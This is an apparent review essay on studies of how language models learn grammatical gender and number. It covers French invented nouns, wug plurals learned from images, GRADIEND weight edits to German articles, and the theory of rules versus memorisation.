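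Both models learned masculine more easily than feminine from an article. Sukumaran and colleagues also gave 25 native French speakers a similar task with invented nouns, keeping the example on the screen while the speakers completed the test sentence. The speakers also showed a strong masculine bias, but on relative pronouns. For nouns with ambiguous endings, their accuracy was above 75% except on feminine relative pronouns, where it was 62.9% after an adjective and 52.8% after a participle. They scored 98.1% on familiar nouns.

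The 52.8% does not show that French speakers lack a category of gender, since they may have gone by how the invented noun sounded or completed the sentence without looking closely at the example. A model could also fail a test like this for reasons unrelated to whether it represents gender, so success is more informative than failure.

### Which words changed

In *je vois la rachire* ("I see the rachire"), the article comes before the noun, so the model learns about the noun by being corrected on what follows *la*. The training step changes the vector that the model uses to score the correct next word by

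change = η (1 − p) h

Here η is the step size, p is the probability the model assigned to the word, and h is the hidden state at *la*. This hidden state gives high scores to nouns that often follow *la*, so adding part of it to the new noun's vector makes that vector more like those of feminine nouns.

That alone would only make *rachire* more likely after *la*. But these models use the same vector to score a word and to represent it as input, so the change also affects what they predict after the noun. The high scores on adjectives and participles mean that the properties of a noun's vector that make it likely after *la* overlap with those that make *verte* likely after the noun. This is good evidence that constructions share a representation of gender, at least in models that use one set of vectors for both purposes.

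This result is weaker evidence that the gender is stored with the noun. The training step could change every embedding in the vocabulary, and in the transformer it substantially changed the embedding of *le*, even when *le* was not in the examples and the new noun was feminine. If the noun alone carried its gender, changing the noun's embedding would be enough. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the transformer may instead group nouns, adjectives and articles by how often they occur together, so that learning a noun's gender also changes the embeddings of related words.

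The change in *le* may have a simpler explanation. The same training step changes the vector of every other word v by −η p(v) h, which lowers the scores of words that the model wrongly predicted. *Le* is likely after *je vois*, so an example that continues with *la* or *l'* will change its vector whatever the gender of the noun. This would explain why *la* hardly changed only if the model predicted *le* much more often than *la*, and Sukumaran and colleagues don't report whether it did.

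The change to *le* is also unlikely to have affected the scores, because the test sentences that Sukumaran and colleagues print don't contain it. Words that appear in both the examples and the tests are more of a problem. When the model learned from an adjective or participle, both the example and the test sentence began with *je vois l'*. Training could have added some feminine gender information to the embedding of *l'*, which could then have affected the test. As a control, Sukumaran and colleagues propose updating only the new noun.

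Averaging two nouns to make a new one creates another difficulty. If the new noun starts halfway between *bague* (ring) and *bracelet*, a small shift towards *bague* could bring with it everything the model has stored about that word, including its agreement with *verte* and *laquelle*. The model would then be treating the new noun by analogy with *bague*, not applying a general gender feature. Sukumaran and colleagues checked that the new nouns moved in the expected direction along the line between the two original nouns, but this would happen under either explanation. A new noun that isn't close to any existing noun would be a better test.

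### Nouns learned from pictures

In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) used a stricter design to study number in English. They added two new words, *wug* and *wugs*, to the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text. The model receives the words as two unrelated tokens, so the *-s* is not in its input. Their vectors started as random variations on the average vector of 28 singular nouns and their plurals. Training changed only these two vectors, so the new information could not alter the vector of any other word.

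One version of the experiment taught number entirely through images. The model saw one imaginary creature with a caption such as "Look at the wug", or two creatures with "Look at the wugs". The captions differed only in the new word, so the rest of the caption didn't indicate its number. Another version used no images and indicated number with phrases such as "One wug" and "Several wugs". Each version had 30 training examples.

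The test used only text. The model had to score sentences like *The tiny wug near the trees jumps* higher than the same sentences with *jump*. Up to three nouns of the opposite grammatical number stood between the subject and the verb. Both models did better than chance however many nouns intervened, whether they had learned from text or images, but they did worse than on familiar nouns.

After learning from images, the smaller model averaged 74.4% accuracy. When Studdiford and Misra repeated this with other drawings, accuracy fell to 67.4% with a different creature and 69.5% with plain pink blobs. The effect appeared with all three sets of drawings, but its size depended on which set was used.

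They also measured where the new vectors ended up along the line from the average plural noun to the average singular one. *Wug* moved towards the singular nouns and *wugs* towards the plural ones. Both moved further when the model learned from images than from text.

Before adding the new words, Studdiford and Misra used familiar nouns to find interventions that switch the verb between singular and plural. These interventions also worked on sentences with the new words, and their effect did not differ significantly between words learned from images and words learned from text. The estimated difference in log-odds was −0.07, with a standard error of 0.15, so a large difference is unlikely.

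However, two of the four methods are poor evidence for this, because they add a fixed "plural" or "singular" vector to the hidden state, which could change the verb even if the model had learned nothing about the new noun. The other two are distributed alignment search and attribution patching, which copies the individual values with the largest estimated effect on the verb. Both copy from a sentence about *wugs* into one about *wug*, or the reverse, so they can only work if the model already treats the two words differently.

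The results are strong evidence that the model can handle agreement with a noun it has never seen next to *are* or *several*. Co-occurrence still played a part, since the model had earlier learned to connect images with text, probably including pictures of several dogs with the word *dogs*. But it had to apply that connection to a new noun and then to verbs that never appeared in the captions.

As with the translated sentences in the previous section, the model could be using the meaning "more than one" instead of grammatical number. A picture can't help with grammatical gender, because nothing about a fork shows that *Gabel* is feminine. To identify the gender, a model depends on the words around the noun.

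### How GRADIEND changes a German article

German articles allow a different test. *Der* is both the masculine nominative and the feminine dative, so researchers can change the model's choice in one use and see how this affects the other. Drechsel and colleagues did this by changing the model's weights with GRADIEND, a method Drechsel and Herbold (2025) developed to study and reduce social bias.

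It relies on gradients. The gradient for a word lists how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect its error on that word, and ordinary training uses it to decide how to adjust the weights. To find the weights involved in switching between *der* and *die* in the nominative, GRADIEND proceeds as follows:

1. Hide the article in a sentence such as *Der Löffel ist alt* ("The spoon is old").
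2. Compute one gradient for the correct article *der* and another for the alternative *die*.
3. Subtract the second from the first. If the gradients for three weights are (2, 5, 0) and (−2, 5, 1), the difference is (4, 0, −1). The second weight matters equally for both articles, so it drops out.
4. Do the same for sentences with feminine nominative nouns, where *die* is correct and *der* is the alternative.
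5. Train a small network to compress the gradient g for the alternative article into one number and to predict the difference from it:

z = tanh(w · g + b), predicted difference = z d + c

Training pushes z towards 1 for one direction of the swap and −1 for the other. For the ten remaining combinations of gender and case, the network learns to predict no difference, which pushes z towards 0. The list d has one entry for each weight in the language model. Changing the weights by adding or subtracting a small multiple of d makes the model favour *die* or *der*.

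Drechsel and colleagues trained such changes for 19 combinations of gender and case swaps in each of six models. They used German Wikipedia sentences and chose the strength of each change so that the model kept at least 99% of its performance on text without articles.

### What a rule would predict

Suppose the change from *der* to *die* was trained on nominative sentences. A general change of gender should carry over to the other cases, while a stored association between *der* and *die* should favour *die* wherever *der* is correct, which Drechsel and colleagues call spillover. The table shows which article should become more likely:

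| Sentence | Correct article | Change to this setting only | General change of gender | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nominative | *der* | *die* | *die* | *die* |
| Masculine accusative | *den* | no change | *die* | no change |
| Masculine dative | *dem* | no change | *der* | no change |
| Feminine dative | *der* | no change | no change | *die* |

The last row is the most useful because a noun in the feminine dative is already feminine, so changing its gender can't be what makes *die* more likely there.

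These are the average increases in the probability of *die*, in percentage points, after applying the change trained on the nominative. *Der* is correct in the first three settings.

| Model | Parameters | Masculine nominative | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive | Text without articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 109 million | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 124 million | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
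| EuroBERT | 212 million | 7.36 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| GBERT | 336 million | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| ModernGBERT | 1.1 billion | 10.67 | 7.28 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.2 billion | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the increases in the first three columns of results are statistically significant, even those that round to zero. ModernGBERT has clear spillover, but in EuroBERT the effect in the feminine dative is only about 7% of the effect in the nominative.

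Drechsel and colleagues looked at all twelve combinations of gender and case and found that some probabilities changed as a general rule would predict, some did not change, and some moved in the opposite direction. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations.

They also suggest that larger models may memorise less, because Llama did not show the spillover pattern in the probability of *der*. The table gives little support for this, since ModernGBERT, the second-largest model, has the most spillover. In Llama, the change barely affected even the setting it was trained on. Relative to the normal variation between sentences, its effect was slightly larger on text without articles (0.12) than on masculine nominatives (0.10).

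Llama and GermanGPT-2 are also hard to compare with the others because these left-to-right models use an added classifier. It chooses among the six articles using the three or five positions after the gap, and Drechsel and colleagues describe its accuracy as not great. The changes therefore affected the model and classifier together, which may choose articles differently than Llama would on its own.

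Mislabelled sentences are a smaller problem. A program assigned the gender and case labels. Drechsel and colleagues checked 20 sentences per combination and found 82% of the labels correct. The program often confused masculine and neuter genitives, which both take *des*, but rarely confused the different uses of *der*.

### Shared weights

The second main result concerns which weights the changes affect. For each pair of articles, Drechsel and colleagues compared the 1,000 weights that each trained change affected most. The *der*–*die* group, for example, includes a gender swap in the nominative and four case swaps for feminine nouns. The largest overlap between any two changes in a group, averaged over the six models, was between 75% and 90%, depending on the articles. In a control group with different pairs of articles, it was 38.9%.

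They interpret this as evidence that models use the same weights to switch between two articles, whatever the grammatical reason. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the models have memorised the articles. Even a model that followed the rules perfectly would need a last step that turns gender and case into one of six words, and *der* and *die* would be alternatives at that step in every sentence.

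A hypothetical model shows how this leads to spillover. Suppose it always identifies gender and case correctly, then gives each article a score that includes a constant for that article. For both a masculine nominative and a feminine dative noun, *der* scores 5 and *die* scores 1. If these are the only two options, the probability of *die* is 1 / (1 + e⁴), or 1.8%.

If we now train the model towards *die* using only masculine nominatives, one easy way to reduce the error is to raise the constant for *die* by 0.5 and lower the one for *der* by 0.5. The scores are then 4.5 for *der* and 1.5 for *die*, so the probability of *die* rises to 1 / (1 + e³), or 4.7%. It rises by the same amount in the feminine dative, although the model has no memorised associations between nouns and articles. Any other change between *der* and *die* would probably affect these constants too, producing overlapping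 weights.

Drechsel and Herbold were aware of part of this problem, and left the final prediction layers out of the original GRADIEND so that it would change the language model itself. But they included the embeddings and every transformer layer. In BERT and GPT-2, the embedding of *der* is also the vector the model uses to score *der* as an answer, so some of the shared output weights are still included.

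The changes that Drechsel and colleagues trained would allow a better comparison. The masculine–feminine swap in the nominative, between *der* and *die*, could be compared with two swaps between *der* and *dem*: the masculine–feminine swap in the dative and the nominative–dative swap for masculine nouns. If the nominative gender swap shares more weights with the dative gender swap than with the masculine case swap, the articles can't be the reason, because they are the same in both comparisons. A shared gender feature would be a likely explanation.

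The larger gap is that the experiment includes no new nouns. If a model memorises which nouns go with which articles, it should fail on a noun it has never seen with the required article. Drechsel and colleagues couldn't test this because they measured averages over Wikipedia sentences full of familiar nouns.

Studdiford and Misra's method could be adapted to test whether a model has a gender category or has only linked a noun to one article form. Researchers could add a new noun to a bidirectional German model, show it only in the nominative with *der*, and leave all other embeddings unchanged. In the dative, a model with a gender category should prefer *dem*. A model that has only linked the noun to *der* should still prefer *der*, which would be correct only if the noun were feminine.

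### Rules and memory in the same model

German gender requires both memorisation and rules, although Drechsel and colleagues treat them as competing hypotheses. A speaker has to memorise that *Gabel* is feminine, but can then form phrases such as *mit der Gabel* by rule.

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) studied this combination mathematically. In their model, a fraction ε of the training examples have random labels, and the rest have labels that follow a rule. The network has to apply the rule to new examples and remember the random labels. They show that a single network can do both if it has more capacity than the rule requires. In simple networks, the settings that are best for learning the rule can make the network worse at remembering the random labels. In their experiments with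 images, this tradeoff was much weaker in deeper networks.

The theory shows that finding memorised exceptions is no evidence against a rule. A model could learn that nouns in *-chen* are neuter and memorise the gender of *Löffel*, *Gabel* and *Messer* in the same weights. The theory doesn't show how a language model handles German articles.

Memorised associations can even help a model find the rule. In English, the verb usually agrees with both its subject and the nearest noun, so most sentences don't show which of the two matters. *Collocational bootstrapping* (Hobbs and McCoy, 2026) proposes that words that often occur together provide a clue. In *the dog on the couch barks*, the verb probably belongs with *dog*, because dogs bark and couches don't. After enough such cases, a learner could work out that verbs agree with their subjects.

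To test this, they trained two-layer transformers on 12,000 artificial sentences. All the nouns in a sentence had the same number, so the sentences never showed directly which noun the verb agreed with. Hobbs and McCoy varied how predictable the subjects were by giving the r-th most common subject of each verb a probability of

f(r) = K / r^α

With α = 0, all 30 permitted subjects are equally common. As α increases, each verb occurs more often with a single subject. The models did best at about α = 1.4, where the most common subject makes up about 40% of a verb's sentences. At that value, they produced the correct agreement even when a noun of the opposite number was closer to the verb than the subject was, and even when that subject had never appeared with that verb.

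The pairs gave the models too little information about which noun was the subject when the values were much lower. Much higher values led to poor generalisation, perhaps because the models could memorise the pairs. Hobbs and McCoy found that speech to children falls within the range that worked, so a strong link between *dog* and *barks* may be part of how a model learns agreement.

Another way to separate rules from memory is to check which comes first in training. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2's predictions after verbs of giving, such as *sell*, and verbs of motion, such as *walk*. The predictions began to differ between the two classes about 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs in the same class. Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 learns abstract classes first, although both differences appeared at the same time for two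 other classes of verbs.

The order is a poor test of whether a learner has classes. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) applied the same measurements to simulated learners that record each verb separately and have no classes. In 85% of runs with the simplest learner, the classes still seemed to come first. One reason is that the two measurements have different thresholds. Classes count as different as soon as verbs are consistently closer to their own class, however small the distances, whereas verbs within a class must differ by at least a fixed amount. A learner that only memorises verbs can pass the first threshold early if verbs in the same class tend to occur with the same words.

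Even a model that represents a gender well has to learn which words belong to it. *GRUFF* (2026) reports that models nearly always choose the traditional German pronoun that agrees with a noun, even without an earlier pronoun as a guide. For gender-neutral nouns that take newer pronouns such as *xier*, accuracy was close to zero until the text supplied the pronoun. The models could copy *xier* but had not learned to connect it with these nouns, probably because it is rare in their training text.

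Houghton and Kapatsinski question whether a network's knowledge of a class can be separated from its knowledge of individual words. The vector for *Gabel* is a single list of numbers, and the numbers that make it feminine may also help identify it as a fork. On this view, the question of whether the model has learned a rule or memorized words may have no clear answer. Researchers can still measure how far one new fact about a noun spreads. In the French models, it spread from the article to adjectives and participles. Nobody seems to have measured whether it spreads from *der* to *dem* in German.
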